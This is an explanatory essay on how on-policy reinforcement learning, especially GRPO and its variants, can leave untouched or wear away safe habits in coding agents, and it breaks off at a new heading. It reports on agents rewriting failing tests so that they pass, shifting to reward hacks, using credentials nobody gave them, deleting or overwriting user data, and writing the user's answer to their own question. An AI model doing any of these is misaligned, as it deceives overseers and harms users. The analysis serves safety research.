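# Untouched and actively suppressed safe behaviours in on-policy reinforcement learning

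## What does it mean for training to leave a safe behaviour alone or to push against it?

A language model agent is a language model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. It opens files, runs commands, reads the results and chooses the next step. Developers usually train such agents first to imitate examples of good work. The model then attempts tasks itself, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely.

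Many of the safe habits people want from an agent, such as refusing harmful requests or checking before an irreversible step, are already in the model when reinforcement learning begins. Some of these habits apply only in situations that never occur in the model's training attempts, so no update acts on them directly. Others appear in the attempts and lower the score, so training makes them rarer.

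### Imitation first, then practice

The imitation stage is a *warm start*, meaning supervised training on example trajectories, which are full records of how an agent went through a task. Many papers call the same stage a "cold start". Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, reports that DeepSeek uses the term this way, and that its R1 reasoning model began with more than 100,000 filtered examples before its large reinforcement learning run. This stage raises the probability of whatever text the example contains next, so the model learns habits from the examples whether or not those habits would be rewarded.

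Developers pick these examples for conduct as well as skill. *OPRD* (2026), which presents a training method for coding agents, starts with successful coding trajectories and then adds data on following constraints and feedback, because a model that codes well may still ignore a user's requirements or a test error. *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) describes fine-tuning Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 18,749 examples that mix refusals of harmful requests with harmless tool use. The model's safety rate at the start of an interaction rose from 44.1% to 91.4% on one benchmark and from 60.8% to 100% on another, though the model became somewhat less useful. A *seeded behaviour* is one that the model has because of a warm start or other training before reinforcement learning.

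Coding agents usually go through reinforcement learning after supervised training. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) cites the SWE-Master project, in which a warm start followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning for software engineering agents typically still relies on strong supervised initialisation. So a safe habit that a developer teaches a coding agent during supervised training will often have to survive reinforcement learning before anyone uses the agent.

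Lambert defines a *policy* as a function that maps each state to a probability distribution over actions. For an agent, the state is everything in its context so far (the task, the files it has read, the output of its commands), and the action is the text it writes next, including tool calls. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, sampled from the model during training. Reinforcement learning is *on-policy* when it updates the model on rollouts the model has just produced.

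In on-policy training, the situations a model encounters depend on the tasks and on its own actions, whereas in a warm start the people who assemble the examples choose them. For example, an on-policy agent won't come across a password file in a folder if it never lists the folder's contents.

A *reward* is the number a rollout receives, and for a coding agent it often depends on whether tests pass. The *advantage* is how far a rollout or action scored above or below the model's expected average. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for training agents, estimates that average from a group of rollouts for the same prompt. *Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (2026) applies GRPO after a warm start and uses the advantage to steer the model toward sequences with higher relative reward.

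Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, trained a four-billion-parameter model to question simulated patients and then commit to a clinical action. The reward was the value of the action minus 0.03 per question, and each prompt got a group of eight rollouts. Suppose all eight end in an action worth 0.90, but four ask three questions and four ask only one. The three-question rollouts earn 0.81 and the one-question rollouts earn 0.87. The group average is 0.84, so their advantages, before any rescaling, are −0.03 and +0.03 respectively. The update makes careful questioning a little less likely, even though neither approach harmed any patient in the group.

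Many training set-ups also include a *KL penalty*, a term that charges the model for moving its output probabilities away from those of a reference model, usually the model as it stood when reinforcement learning began. Training then maximises

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the reference model),

where the KL divergence is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small one leaves it freer to pursue reward. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, used a β of 0.001, which is a light charge when rewards run from 0 to 1.

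### A coding agent with four habits

Suppose a coding agent learned four habits from its warm start. It refuses to write malware, asks before deleting files, reports failing tests instead of altering them, and uses only the credentials its user gave it. Each habit has a *trigger*, the kind of situation that calls for it.

Suppose this agent now trains on ordinary coding tasks. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max System Card* (2025) lists creating pull requests (proposed changes to a code base), code review, frontend coding and question answering among the model's training tasks, which is a fair picture of ordinary work. Suppose also that the reward counts passed tests and that nobody is available to answer the agent during a rollout.

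| Habit | Trigger | Do ordinary tasks bring it up? | Does the habit cost reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses to write malware | A request for malicious code | Almost never | No rollout shows it; it would if such requests came with tests to pass |
| Asks before deleting files | A step that would delete files | Often | Yes, when nobody answers |
| Reports failing tests instead of altering them | Tests that the agent cannot make pass | Often, on hard tasks | Yes, if the grader runs the altered tests |
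| Uses only the credentials its user gave it | Another key or password within reach | Rarely, in a clean environment | Yes, if the key opens something the task needs |

The malware row is the easiest. Ordinary coding training neither rewards nor penalises refusing to write malware, because people who collect bug reports and feature requests for training have no reason to include ransomware tasks. A developer can train on harmful requests separately, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) mentions specialised safety training for harmful tasks alongside reinforcement learning on real coding work.

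Deletion is different because a routine request can involve it without saying so. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) gives "clean the folder" and "reset the branch" as examples of simple instructions that can mask commands which destroy data. Under the assumptions above, an agent that stops to ask gets no reply. It loses at least a step, and the rollout may end with the work undone and the tests failing.

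When a test fails, whether training pushes against reporting the failure depends largely on the grader. If the grader runs the test files as the agent left them, an agent that rewrites the failing test gets the full reward and an agent that reports the failure does not. A similar problem arises without any cheating when the tests themselves are wrong. The essay *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* considers a coding agent whose reward includes the number of test cases passed, and points out that an agent motivated to pass only the correct tests earns less than one that also passes the erroneous ones.

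The credentials row is the hardest to fill in without inspecting the training environments. A freshly built container (an isolated environment for running code) may hold only the keys the task needs, but a copy of a real company's repository may well hold a forgotten access token, which the model could use to finish a task after hitting a permission error.

### Untouched, suppressed, neutral, reinforced

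We can distinguish these cases by two quantities. The *visit rate* is the share of rollouts in which the trigger occurs. The *reward difference* is the average reward when the model behaves safely at the trigger minus the average reward when it does the alternative.

- An *untouched* behaviour is one whose trigger never comes up in the rollouts. The visit rate is zero and no update acts on the behaviour directly. Refusing malware is untouched in ordinary coding practice.
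- A *suppressed* behaviour comes up and earns less reward than the alternative, so that updates make it rarer. Asking before deleting is suppressed when nobody answers.
- A *neutral* behaviour comes up and makes no difference to reward. If the grader restores the original test files before scoring, rewriting a test gains the agent nothing, and reporting the failure costs it nothing.
- A *reinforced* behaviour comes up and earns more than the alternative. If the grader gives zero to any rollout with altered test files and partial credit for an accurate report, honest reporting pays.

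A safe behaviour may survive training because its trigger never came up in the rollouts, because it didn't affect the reward, or because it increased the reward. Its survival therefore doesn't show that training left it untouched. Even a behaviour whose trigger never came up can change through *spill-over*, in which updates made in other situations affect it because they alter the same network.

The boundaries between these categories are blurry in practice. A visit rate of zero means only that no visits occurred in a finite number of rollouts. Kim and colleagues trained on 2,000 prompts with eight rollouts each, for three passes, or about 48,000 rollouts in total. In that run, a trigger with a visit rate of one in 10,000 would come up about five times, and one would want to know what the model did those times before calling the behaviour untouched.

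The habit also has to be described narrowly enough. "Asks before deleting files" covers deleting temporary build files, which happens all the time in coding tasks, and deleting a user's only copy of a thesis, which hardly ever happens. Training may suppress asking in the common case and never reach the rare one. Whether the model then still asks about the thesis depends on how much the suppression spills over from the common case, and we can't tell that by labelling the whole habit "untouched" or "suppressed".

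### Why a test after the warm start cannot tell them apart

Suppose a developer tests the agent right after the warm start. She writes a hundred requests for malware and a hundred tasks that call for deleting files. The agent behaves safely in 95 of each, so the two safe behaviours look equally reliable at this point.

The test measures how often the model behaves safely *given that the trigger comes up*, which the developer has ensured. The visit rate and the reward difference depend on training tasks and a scoring rule that have not yet acted on the model. Testing a thousand requests of each kind would make the two percentages more precise, but it would not show which of the habits the coming run will weaken. The 91.4% safety rate after fine-tuning in *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* is limited as a forecast in the same way, because it describes a starting point.

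In Murphy and Saenz's medication-refill task, the warm start taught the model to gather information carefully before acting. Under GRPO, with a penalty of 0.03 per question, the model began to ask fewer questions. Total reward went up, but results on high-risk cases got worse.

The drop in questions on high-risk cases makes this look like the erosion of a safe habit. Asking fewer questions is not always a loss, since a question that could not change the decision wastes the patient's time. The evidence is thin: the cases were synthetic, there was only one training seed, and only seven of the sixty cases held out for that task were high-risk. Still, it shows a pattern that a test of the warm-started model would have missed, because that model asked carefully and the penalty for asking had not yet taken effect.

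A developer can save a safe habit that training is suppressing by raising the reward for safe behaviour at its trigger. The same change has no direct effect on an untouched habit, because no rollout contains the trigger and so none receives the extra reward. To change an untouched habit through reward, the developer must first include its trigger in training.

### The same habit under a different training mix

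Each of the four labels describes a behaviour in a given training mix, meaning the tasks, the environment in which the model attempts them, and the reward. The same behaviour can therefore have different labels in different mixes. Refusing to write malware is untouched when the tasks are ordinary bug fixes. If the mix also includes requests for malware, the refusal is suppressed when the reward is for working code and reinforced when the reward is for declining.

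Kim and colleagues did something close to this last step, for harmful requests in general. After a light warm start, they ran GRPO on a mix of harmful, harmless and ambiguous prompts, rewarding safety on the harmful ones and helpfulness on the rest. Refusals therefore came up in training and could earn reward. When they trained on harmful prompts alone, reward levelled off quickly, responses got shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too. Reinforcing refusal can make a model refuse too much, and the harmless prompts were included so that needless refusals would earn less reward.

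OpenAI changed a coding habit in a similar way. It had found that its Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they encountered a user's edits mid-task. A model has little chance to learn to leave such edits alone if no user appears in its rollouts. For GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI therefore added a simulated user to the reinforcement learning rollouts, had it make conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for not reverting them. OpenAI also added cautionary prompting to the product, so we can't attribute the whole effect to the training.

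OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the next step, training the models to avoid overwriting a user's data without the extra prompting. The flagship version scored slightly below its predecessor, GPT-5.5, on avoidance alone and matched it on finishing the task without overwriting anything. The card also reports that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, though at low absolute rates, so rewarding the models for not overwriting data evidently did not make them more restrained in general.

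A behaviour can also change from untouched to suppressed, or back, during a run, even if the developer changes nothing, because the model's own actions help determine which triggers come up. As an agent gets better at programming, it meets fewer tests it cannot pass, so situations that call for honest reporting come up less often. An agent that learns to search a file system more widely finds more keys that nobody gave it, so a habit of not using such keys, which training left untouched in the first week, may be lowering its reward by the third.

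## When does a reinforcement learning update act on a behaviour?

Whether training weakens a safe habit depends on how often its trigger comes up, how much reward the model loses by following the habit, and how consistently the model still follows it. The rule for computing updates from rollouts determines how these quantities combine, so we can use it to work out which habits training affects directly and how quickly it weakens them relative to one another.

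### From rollouts to an update

A model's average reward is the sum, over every rollout it could produce, of that rollout's probability times its reward. Training moves the model's weights along the gradient (written ∇), the direction that raises this average fastest. A rollout's reward doesn't depend on the weights, so the average can rise only if high-scoring rollouts become more probable.

Lambert derives the gradient from a fact of calculus: a small change in a probability P equals P times the change in log P. This turns a sum over all possible rollouts, which nobody could compute, into an average over rollouts that the model actually samples:

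gradient = average over rollouts of [reward × ∇ log P(rollout)]

A rollout's probability is the product of the probability of getting that task, the model's probability for each action it took, and the environment's probability for each response. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. The model's weights don't affect which task comes up or how a file system responds to a given command, so only the terms for the model's actions contribute to the gradient.

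We can also subtract a baseline from the reward without changing the average update, because the probabilities of the possible actions always sum to one. If the baseline is the reward expected in that situation, what remains is the advantage:

gradient = average over rollouts of the sum over steps of [A(s, a) × ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here π(a | s) is the model's probability of taking action a in situation s, and A(s, a) is the advantage of doing so. The second factor is the direction in weight space that makes the action more likely. The update moves the weights in that direction if the advantage is positive and in the opposite direction if it is negative.

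Every term in the sum belongs to a step that occurred in some rollout. A situation that no rollout reached contributes nothing.

### One trigger, two actions

Suppose a trigger comes up at most once per rollout, with visit rate v. When it does, the model behaves safely with probability p or does the alternative with probability 1−p. Suppose every situation has its own parameters, so an update made at the trigger changes behaviour only there. Real networks share parameters across situations, but this simplification isolates the update's direct effect.

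At the trigger, the model has two parameters, a score for each action. Only the difference between the scores matters, and it equals the log-odds of the safe action, z = ln(p/(1−p)). At p = 0.95, the odds are 19 to 1 and z is 2.94.

Let D be the safe action's reward minus the alternative's, which is negative if the safe action earns less. The average reward at the trigger weights each action's reward by how often the model takes that action. Subtracting this average from each reward gives the safe action an advantage of (1−p)·D and the alternative an advantage of −p·D, where p is the probability that the model takes the safe action.

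Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, state the gradient for models of this kind. The score of an action changes in proportion to how often the situation comes up, times the probability of the action, times its advantage. For our two actions this gives

- safe action: v × p × (1−p)·D
- alternative: v × (1−p) × (−p·D)

The two changes are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the log-odds change at the rate

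dz/dt = 2 · v · p(1−p) · D

with the learning rate absorbed into the unit of time. The factor of 2 appears because each action has its own score. A model with one score for the whole choice would lack it, and none of the comparisons below would change.

### Where the direct effect vanishes

The rate is a product, so it is zero if any factor is zero.

If the trigger never comes up, v = 0 and the other factors don't matter. For example, a training run of ordinary bug fixes would not act directly on the refusal to write malware, however long the run or large the learning rate. This is true even if the reward function would give working ransomware the maximum reward, which would make D strongly negative.

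The same holds for bad habits that the warm start taught by accident. Mei and colleagues strengthened the mathematical guarantee that this sort of training eventually learns the best action in every situation. That guarantee assumes that every situation has some chance of occurring at the start.

If the model always behaves safely when the trigger comes up, p = 1 and it never tries an alternative whose reward could change its behaviour. In this mathematical model, p can approach 1 but never reach it, so a high p slows the decline without stopping it. The factor p(1−p) falls from 0.25 at p = 0.5 to about 0.048 at p = 0.95 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. Mei and colleagues give an example in which the best action is very rare and the gradient is tiny, even though the model is missing out on a lot of reward. This is a drawback when teaching a skill, but when a safe habit reduces reward, the "best"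 action is the unsafe one, and its rarity slows the loss of the habit.

If both actions earn the same reward, D = 0 and the average update favours neither. A 2026 toy model by Geodesic, a research group that studies the state of models before reinforcement learning, extends this case by adding a third action that earns less. The two better actions have the same positive advantage, but the one the model takes more often gets the larger update, because the update multiplies advantage by probability. Its lead grows as long as the model still sometimes takes the worse action. A safe habit that doesn't affect reward and starts out common could therefore become more common while the model is still learning the task.

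### How long does a reversal take?

When D is negative and v is above zero, p falls towards zero in this model. Seeding the habit more firmly only delays this. To find the delay, we add up the time that z spends at each value on its way down. The time for p to fall to 0.5 is

(odds − 1/odds + 2·ln odds) / (2·v·|D|)

where odds = p/(1−p) at the start. The numerator is about 24.8 from p = 0.95 and about 108 from p = 0.99. As a base case, take a trigger that comes up in one rollout in a hundred and a habit that costs a tenth of the full reward.

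| Starting p | Visit rate v | Reward difference D | Time for p to reach 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 12,400 |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | −0.1 | 1,240 |
| 0.95 | 0.001 | −0.1 | 124,000 |
| 0.95 | 0.01 | −1 | 1,240 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 54,100 |
| 0.999 | 0.01 | −0.1 | 506,000 |

These times aren't in training steps, so we compare them with the time needed to learn a skill the run is meant to teach. Suppose the skill comes up in every rollout, is worth the full reward, and starts at 5%. By the same formula, it takes 12.4 units to reach 50%. The base-case habit takes a thousand times as long to fall from 95% to 50%, so if the skill took 50 updates, the habit would take about 50,000.

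The average pressure on a habit depends on the visit rate and the reward difference only through their product. A habit that is triggered once in a thousand rollouts and loses the full reward is under the same average pressure as one that is triggered once in ten rollouts and loses a hundredth of the reward. A developer who looks only for habits that lose a lot of reward each time will miss some that lose little but that the agent exercises constantly.

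Small differences in a behaviour's starting probability can greatly change how long it lasts. A behaviour that starts at 99% lasts more than four times as long as one that starts at 95%, though the two are hard to tell apart with a test of a hundred prompts.

The decline is also very uneven. From a start of 99%, the fall to 95% takes about 77% of the time to reversal, and the fall from 95% to 50% takes the remaining 23%. Falling from 50% to 5% then takes as long as falling from 95% to 50%. Halfway to the reversal, the model still behaves safely about 98% of the time. A habit that looks stable for most of a run may therefore not have reached the steep part of its decline yet.

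Geodesic's toy model contains a similar delay. An honest attempt earns an average reward of 0.8, because the model can solve only 80% of the tasks, while a hack that always works earns 1. When the hack starts out rare, the model first learns to make honest attempts, then shifts to the hack with more training.

### What happens when the samples are few

The smooth equation describes an average over infinitely many samples, but a real update uses only a few. If p = 0.99 and all eight rollouts in a group reach the trigger, the chance that at least one contains the alternative is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 8%. In the other 92% of groups, all eight behave safely. If nothing else affects the reward, they all score the same, every advantage is zero, and the group produces no update.

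Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call a group "silent" when its rollouts all pass or all fail, so that it gives no update. With pass/fail rewards, success probability p and G rollouts, a group is silent with probability pᴳ + (1−p)ᴳ. They applied this formula to an eight-billion-parameter model's recorded success rates on 215,608 maths problems and found that, with groups of eight, 44% of the problems would give no update. They also simulated training on 6,000 prompts, each with a single adjustable parameter, and the share of silent groups matched the formula almost perfectly. The simulation is good support for the arithmetic, but it is not evidence about a full language model.

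Silent groups make a safe habit erode in sudden steps. In a run of about 48,000 rollouts, the size Kim and colleagues used, a trigger with a visit rate of 0.01 comes up about 480 times. At p = 0.99, the model produces the alternative about five times, and each attempt that earns more reward makes the next one slightly more likely. At p = 0.999, there is a 62% chance that the model never produces the alternative, if p doesn't change in the meantime. Two runs from the same starting model could end differently because one of them happened to produce the alternative early.

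In Geodesic's simulations, when two actions earned the same reward and started out equally likely, individual runs ended with very different mixtures of them. The mixtures varied more with small groups and a high learning rate. With the honest and hacking actions, some starting points that looked safe under the smooth equation still led to hacking in a fraction of runs.

*Convergence and Regret of the Policy Gradient for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) analyses the same two-action choice with noisy rewards. Besides the effect of the reward gap, it finds a term proportional to the learning rate that comes purely from noise and moves the probability towards one half. The smooth equation is therefore reasonably accurate only when the learning rate is small.

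The 8% figure also assumes that all eight rollouts reach the trigger. Often only one will, because the others take a route that involves no deletion. If that one rollout stops to ask and loses 0.1, it scores below the group average, and the update makes asking less likely even though no rollout deleted anything without permission. Each such update has a small effect when p is near 1, because the gradient of the log-probability is proportional to 1−p. But these updates are more frequent than the jolts, and as long as the algorithm only subtracts the group average, their effects add up to the same average rate.

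### How GRPO can make a small cost large

In the calculation so far, a habit that costs a tenth of the reward wears away ten times more slowly than one that costs all of it. Standard GRPO can erase that difference. After subtracting the group's average reward, it divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards in the group spread:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

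Suppose all eight rollouts for a prompt finish the task. Six delete files without asking and score 1.0. Two ask permission first and score 0.9. The mean is 0.975, so the raw advantages are +0.025 and −0.075. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.043 gives +0.58 and −1.73.

Now suppose that asking had reduced the reward to zero, so that six rollouts score 1 and two score 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages are again +0.58 and −1.73. In this group, a habit that loses a tenth of the reward gets the same advantage as one that loses all of it.

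The exact figures depend on the formula for the standard deviation. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) divides by n−1 instead of n, which would give +0.54 and −1.62 here, but the two cases still match. The effect is strongest in groups of two. As *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out, the division then keeps only the sign of the reward difference, so the size of the penalty does not affect the advantages. In the earlier example with Murphy and Saenz's penalty per question, the division would turn advantages of −0.03 and +0.03 into −1 and +1.

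A small penalty stays small after normalisation if another part of the reward varies more within the group. Suppose four of the eight rollouts finish the task, and one success and one failure include a request for permission. The standard deviation of the rewards is then about 0.5, nearly all of it from task success.

| Rollout | Reward | Advantage after division |
|---|---|---|
| Finished, did not ask (three rollouts) | 1.0 | +1.05 |
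| Finished, asked | 0.9 | +0.85 |
| Failed, did not ask (three rollouts) | 0.0 | −0.95 |
| Failed, asked | −0.1 | −1.15 |

Asking now lowers the advantage by about 0.2, compared with 2.3 in the group where every rollout finished. The successful rollout that asked still gets a positive advantage, so on its own it makes asking more likely. The penalty for asking appears only on average, over many groups.

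Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, give a bound that fits this contrast. With groups of eight and rewards of only 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation stays within a factor of 1.51 of multiplying by a constant. With fractional rewards, there is no such limit on how far the division can magnify a small difference. In one of their runs with averaged rewards, the model's KL divergence rose from 0.6 to 47 after about 850 steps. Another model trained normally in a similar set-up with a control on output length, so they describe their bound as a worst case. Their trainer also adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation before dividing, which would spare a habit only if it lowered the reward by a similarly small amount.

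We can also redo the reversal time. Bay and Yearick show that for pass/fail rewards and large groups, the average push is proportional to √(p(1−p)) with the division and to p(1−p) without it. The division removes the scale of the reward, so the same result holds when the two possible rewards are 0.9 and 1.0. If every rollout in a group reaches the trigger and nothing else affects the reward, the time for p to fall to 0.5 becomes

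(√odds − 1/√odds) / v

and D has disappeared. From p = 0.99 with v = 0.01, the time is about 985 units instead of 54,100. Groups of eight are slower, because most of them contain no alternative, but even there the average push at p = 0.99 is more than 25 times what it would be without the division.

In Bay and Yearick's simulation, the share of groups with identical scores rose during training because the model came to solve more prompts on every attempt. If the reward is only pass or fail, those groups no longer contribute to the update. If the reward also includes a small penalty for questions or extra steps, that penalty is the only remaining source of difference within those groups, and dividing by the spread of scores makes it as large as an ordinary difference in reward. A habit that incurs a small penalty may therefore come under the most pressure late in a run, once the agent has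 mastered its tasks. This is a prediction from the formula, and the simulation did not include any safety habits.

Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies random differences in reward. *RAGEN-2* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, shows that this makes updates noisiest for the prompts whose rewards vary least. If all eight rollouts in a group succeed but one loses a few hundredths of a point to a grader glitch, whatever that rollout did gets a large negative advantage. A behaviour can be penalised this way even if it doesn't actually lower reward. These penalties should average out over many groups, but may not over a few.

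### Which methods drop the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), the best-known variant that doesn't divide by the spread. They objected that the division gives extra weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. The related method RLOO (REINFORCE Leave-One-Out) also skips this division and compares each rollout with the average of the others in its group. Lambert shows that Dr. GRPO and RLOO give the same advantages up to a constant.

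Others have dropped the division because their rewards are graded instead of pass/fail. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, removed it because it amplified noise in graded rewards. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) also drops it, noting that rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1 get about the same advantages after division as rewards of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55, though the quality gaps in the first set are ten times larger. It reports faster improvement without the division.

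The table gives the gap in advantage between asking and not asking in the group where all eight rollouts finish and asking costs 0.1.

| Method | Divides by the group's spread? | Gap caused by a cost of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Yes | 2.3 |
| GSPO (a version that treats each response as one unit when limiting updates) | Yes | 2.3 |
| DAPO (a version that discards uninformative groups) | Yes, in the groups it keeps | 2.3, or none if it discards the group |
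| Scaling by the spread of the whole batch | No, uses the batch | About 0.2, if the batch spread is 0.5 |
| Dr. GRPO | No | 0.1 |
| RLOO | No | 0.11 |

The DAPO entry depends on whether the filter uses task accuracy or total reward. Bay and Yearick describe the filter as removing prompts on which every rollout is right or every rollout is wrong. Filtering on task accuracy would discard this group, along with its cost, while filtering on total reward would keep it because the rewards are not all identical.

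The gaps in the table are most useful when compared with the gap between success and failure in the same run. Their absolute size doesn't show how fast training changes the behaviour, since a developer who drops the division by the standard deviation may also raise the learning rate. Under Dr. GRPO, the penalty for asking is always a tenth of the success-failure gap, but under standard GRPO it can be as large as that gap when task success doesn't vary within a group.

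Developers have reasons to keep the division by the standard deviation. Lambert notes that dropping it gives less weight to hard questions that may be the most instructive, those on which only one or two rollouts succeed. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO raised the average success rate on the hardest quarter of the prompts to 0.99, against 0.88 for Dr. GRPO. Predicting how training will affect a particular habit therefore requires knowing the exact advantage formula, not just that the model was trained with GRPO.

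Standard GRPO also divides each rollout's contribution by its length. Liu and colleagues show that among successful responses this favours short ones, because each of their tokens gets more weight in the update. A habit such as rerunning the tests before reporting adds text, so it may slowly become less common as training favours shorter successful responses, even if it doesn't reduce the reward. Dr. GRPO removes this division too.

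### What the two-action model leaves out

In the model, "asking permission" is a single action with its own score. In a real agent it is a string of tokens, and GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The tokens that ask permission therefore share the credit or blame for everything else in the rollout. This doesn't change the average direction of the update, but it makes the update much noisier, especially in long tasks.

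The model also holds v and D fixed, although both can change as the agent learns. An agent that loses reward whenever it stops to ask might learn to ask less, or to work in ways that need no deletions. In the second case, v falls and the habit of asking survives, mostly because the agent no longer needs it. D also changes if the agent gets better at exploiting the alternative.

GRPO also clips its updates when it makes several from the same batch. Once an action's probability has moved past a set limit in the favoured direction, the action gets no further push from that batch. With a relative limit of 20%, an alternative that starts at 1% would need about 22 batches to reach 50%, if the limit held exactly and every batch contained the alternative. Clipping can therefore slow a reversal that the formula predicts will be fast, and so can a KL penalty, which the model omits.

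The most serious simplification is that each situation has its own parameters, so an update in one situation cannot affect behaviour in another. In a real network, if the visit rate is zero, the trigger contributes no terms to the gradient, but terms from other situations can still change the habit.

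## Which safe behaviours cost an agent reward, and what does training do to them?

The examples so far assumed a value for the reward difference D. In a real run, the tasks, the grader and the training environment determine D. A safe habit can lose reward in four main ways.

### Where the cost comes from

A model that declines to answer gives up the reward a guess might have earned. If the grader gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, and the model would have been right with probability q, then saying "I don't know" has D = −q. This is a large loss on a problem the model solves 60% of the time. On a problem it solves one time in fifty, D is only −0.02, but it is still negative, so abstaining never earns more than guessing under this grader. If the grader instead subtracts c for a wrong answer, guessing earns q − (1−q)c on average, and abstaining becomes the better choice when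 q is below c/(1+c), which is one half when c = 1.

Asking and checking use up turns and tokens. Some developers penalise this directly, as Murphy and Saenz did with their penalty of 0.03 per question. Others limit the number of steps, so an agent that uses three steps to reread a file has three fewer for the repair. Checking can also increase reward. An agent that reruns the tests before it reports will catch some of its own mistakes, so if the reward depends on passing tests, D may well be positive.

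An agent that asks for permission loses much more reward if nobody replies. If the rollout ends there, D is minus the probability that going ahead would have succeeded, which may be close to −1 for a competent agent. If the environment sends a stock message telling the agent to continue, the agent loses only a turn. The penalty for the same request therefore depends heavily on how the environment responds, which has nothing to do with safety.

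Finally, an honest agent doesn't take shortcuts. D is then the honest success rate minus the shortcut's success rate. In Geodesic's toy model, D averages −0.2 and is −1 on the 20% of tasks that the agent can't solve honestly. This loss shrinks as the agent gets better at the tasks, and it disappears if the grader stops rewarding the shortcut.

### When does a question pay for itself?

Suppose a request has two equally likely readings and the agent can carry out either. Guessing succeeds half the time. Asking first always succeeds but reduces the reward by c, so D = 0.5 − c. On a clear request, asking gains nothing, so D = −c. Rewarding only the final result therefore encourages asking about ambiguous requests, as long as the agent can tell them from clear ones. If it can't, and 16% of requests are ambiguous, asking every time gains only 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.08 per request before subtracting c,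 so it lowers the average reward if c is above 0.08.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, measured how much an agent learns to ask for clarification when trained with such a reward. They used GRPO to train a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on questions about financial tables. About 16% of the questions were ambiguous, for example because they didn't give a year when the table listed two. GPT-4o played the user, with access to the intended meaning of each question.

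They then added two reward terms. The first scores each clarifying question by how much the user's reply raises the probability that a frozen reference model assigns to the correct answer. The second adds 0.3 when the model asks about an ambiguous query, and subtracts 0.3 when it fails to ask about an ambiguous query or asks about a clear one.

| What earned reward | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear | Answer score |
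|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 8.7% | 3.5% | 0.683 |
| Final answer and useful replies | 17.1% | 3.6% | 0.736 |
| Final answer and timing | 76.3% | 16.7% | 0.744 |
| All three | 87.3% | 26.0% | 0.795 |

Rewarding the answer did little to increase asking, even though the models that asked more also answered better. The starting point probably explains much of this. The warm start used about 1,300 clarification dialogues, yet the warm-started model never asked a question when tested. If a model almost never asks, most groups of rollouts contain no question for the update to reinforce. The timing reward helps because it rewards the few questions that do appear, even if the final answer is no better.

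The warm start in this experiment failed to produce a habit, so training had none to remove. The experiment shows that training on a final-answer reward can also fail to build a habit that would have raised the reward. It used one training seed and a simulated user who always cooperated, but the gap between 8.7% and 87.3% is too wide for noise alone to explain.

The rewards also led the model to ask unnecessary questions. If 16% of the test queries were ambiguous, as in the dataset as a whole, about three in five of the fully trained model's clarifying questions went to users whose query was already clear. Without the timing reward, the model asked less often, but the share of its questions that failed roughly doubled. In the most common failure, the model wrote a question and then wrote the user's answer itself. For an agent that is supposed to ask before deleting files, this would be worse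 than not asking, because the transcript would contain a permission that nobody gave.

Asking poor clarifying questions can make an agent less successful. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, added a small question-asking model to an agent that handled simulated retail and airline requests. Without it, the agent completed 15.4% of tasks and took an average of 24.2 steps. With an untrained question-asker, success fell to 14.9% and the average rose to 28.1 steps. When they trained the question-asker on another language model's judgements of its questions, success was 13.2%.

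In the design that worked, Deng and colleagues rewarded a question by how much the exchange raised the probability the model gave to the user's true goal, and staying silent earned zero. Success rose to 17.8%, with 25.1 steps and far fewer questions. They also made the simulated user reveal details only in response to specific questions, since with a more helpful user the model could collect the reward by asking something generic. The improvements are small. The test had only 115 retail and 50 airline tasks, so the three-point gain on airline tasks amounts to one or two extra successes per run.

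Rewarding an agent for gaining information would probably do little to encourage it to ask permission. Before deleting a folder, the agent usually knows what the user wants, and the user usually says "yes". Asking therefore earns almost no information reward, while the extra turn still reduces the agent's total reward. Asking matters in the rare case where the user says "no", but a grader that checks only for free disk space doesn't measure whether the agent deleted files the user wanted to keep.

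### What happened to "I don't know"

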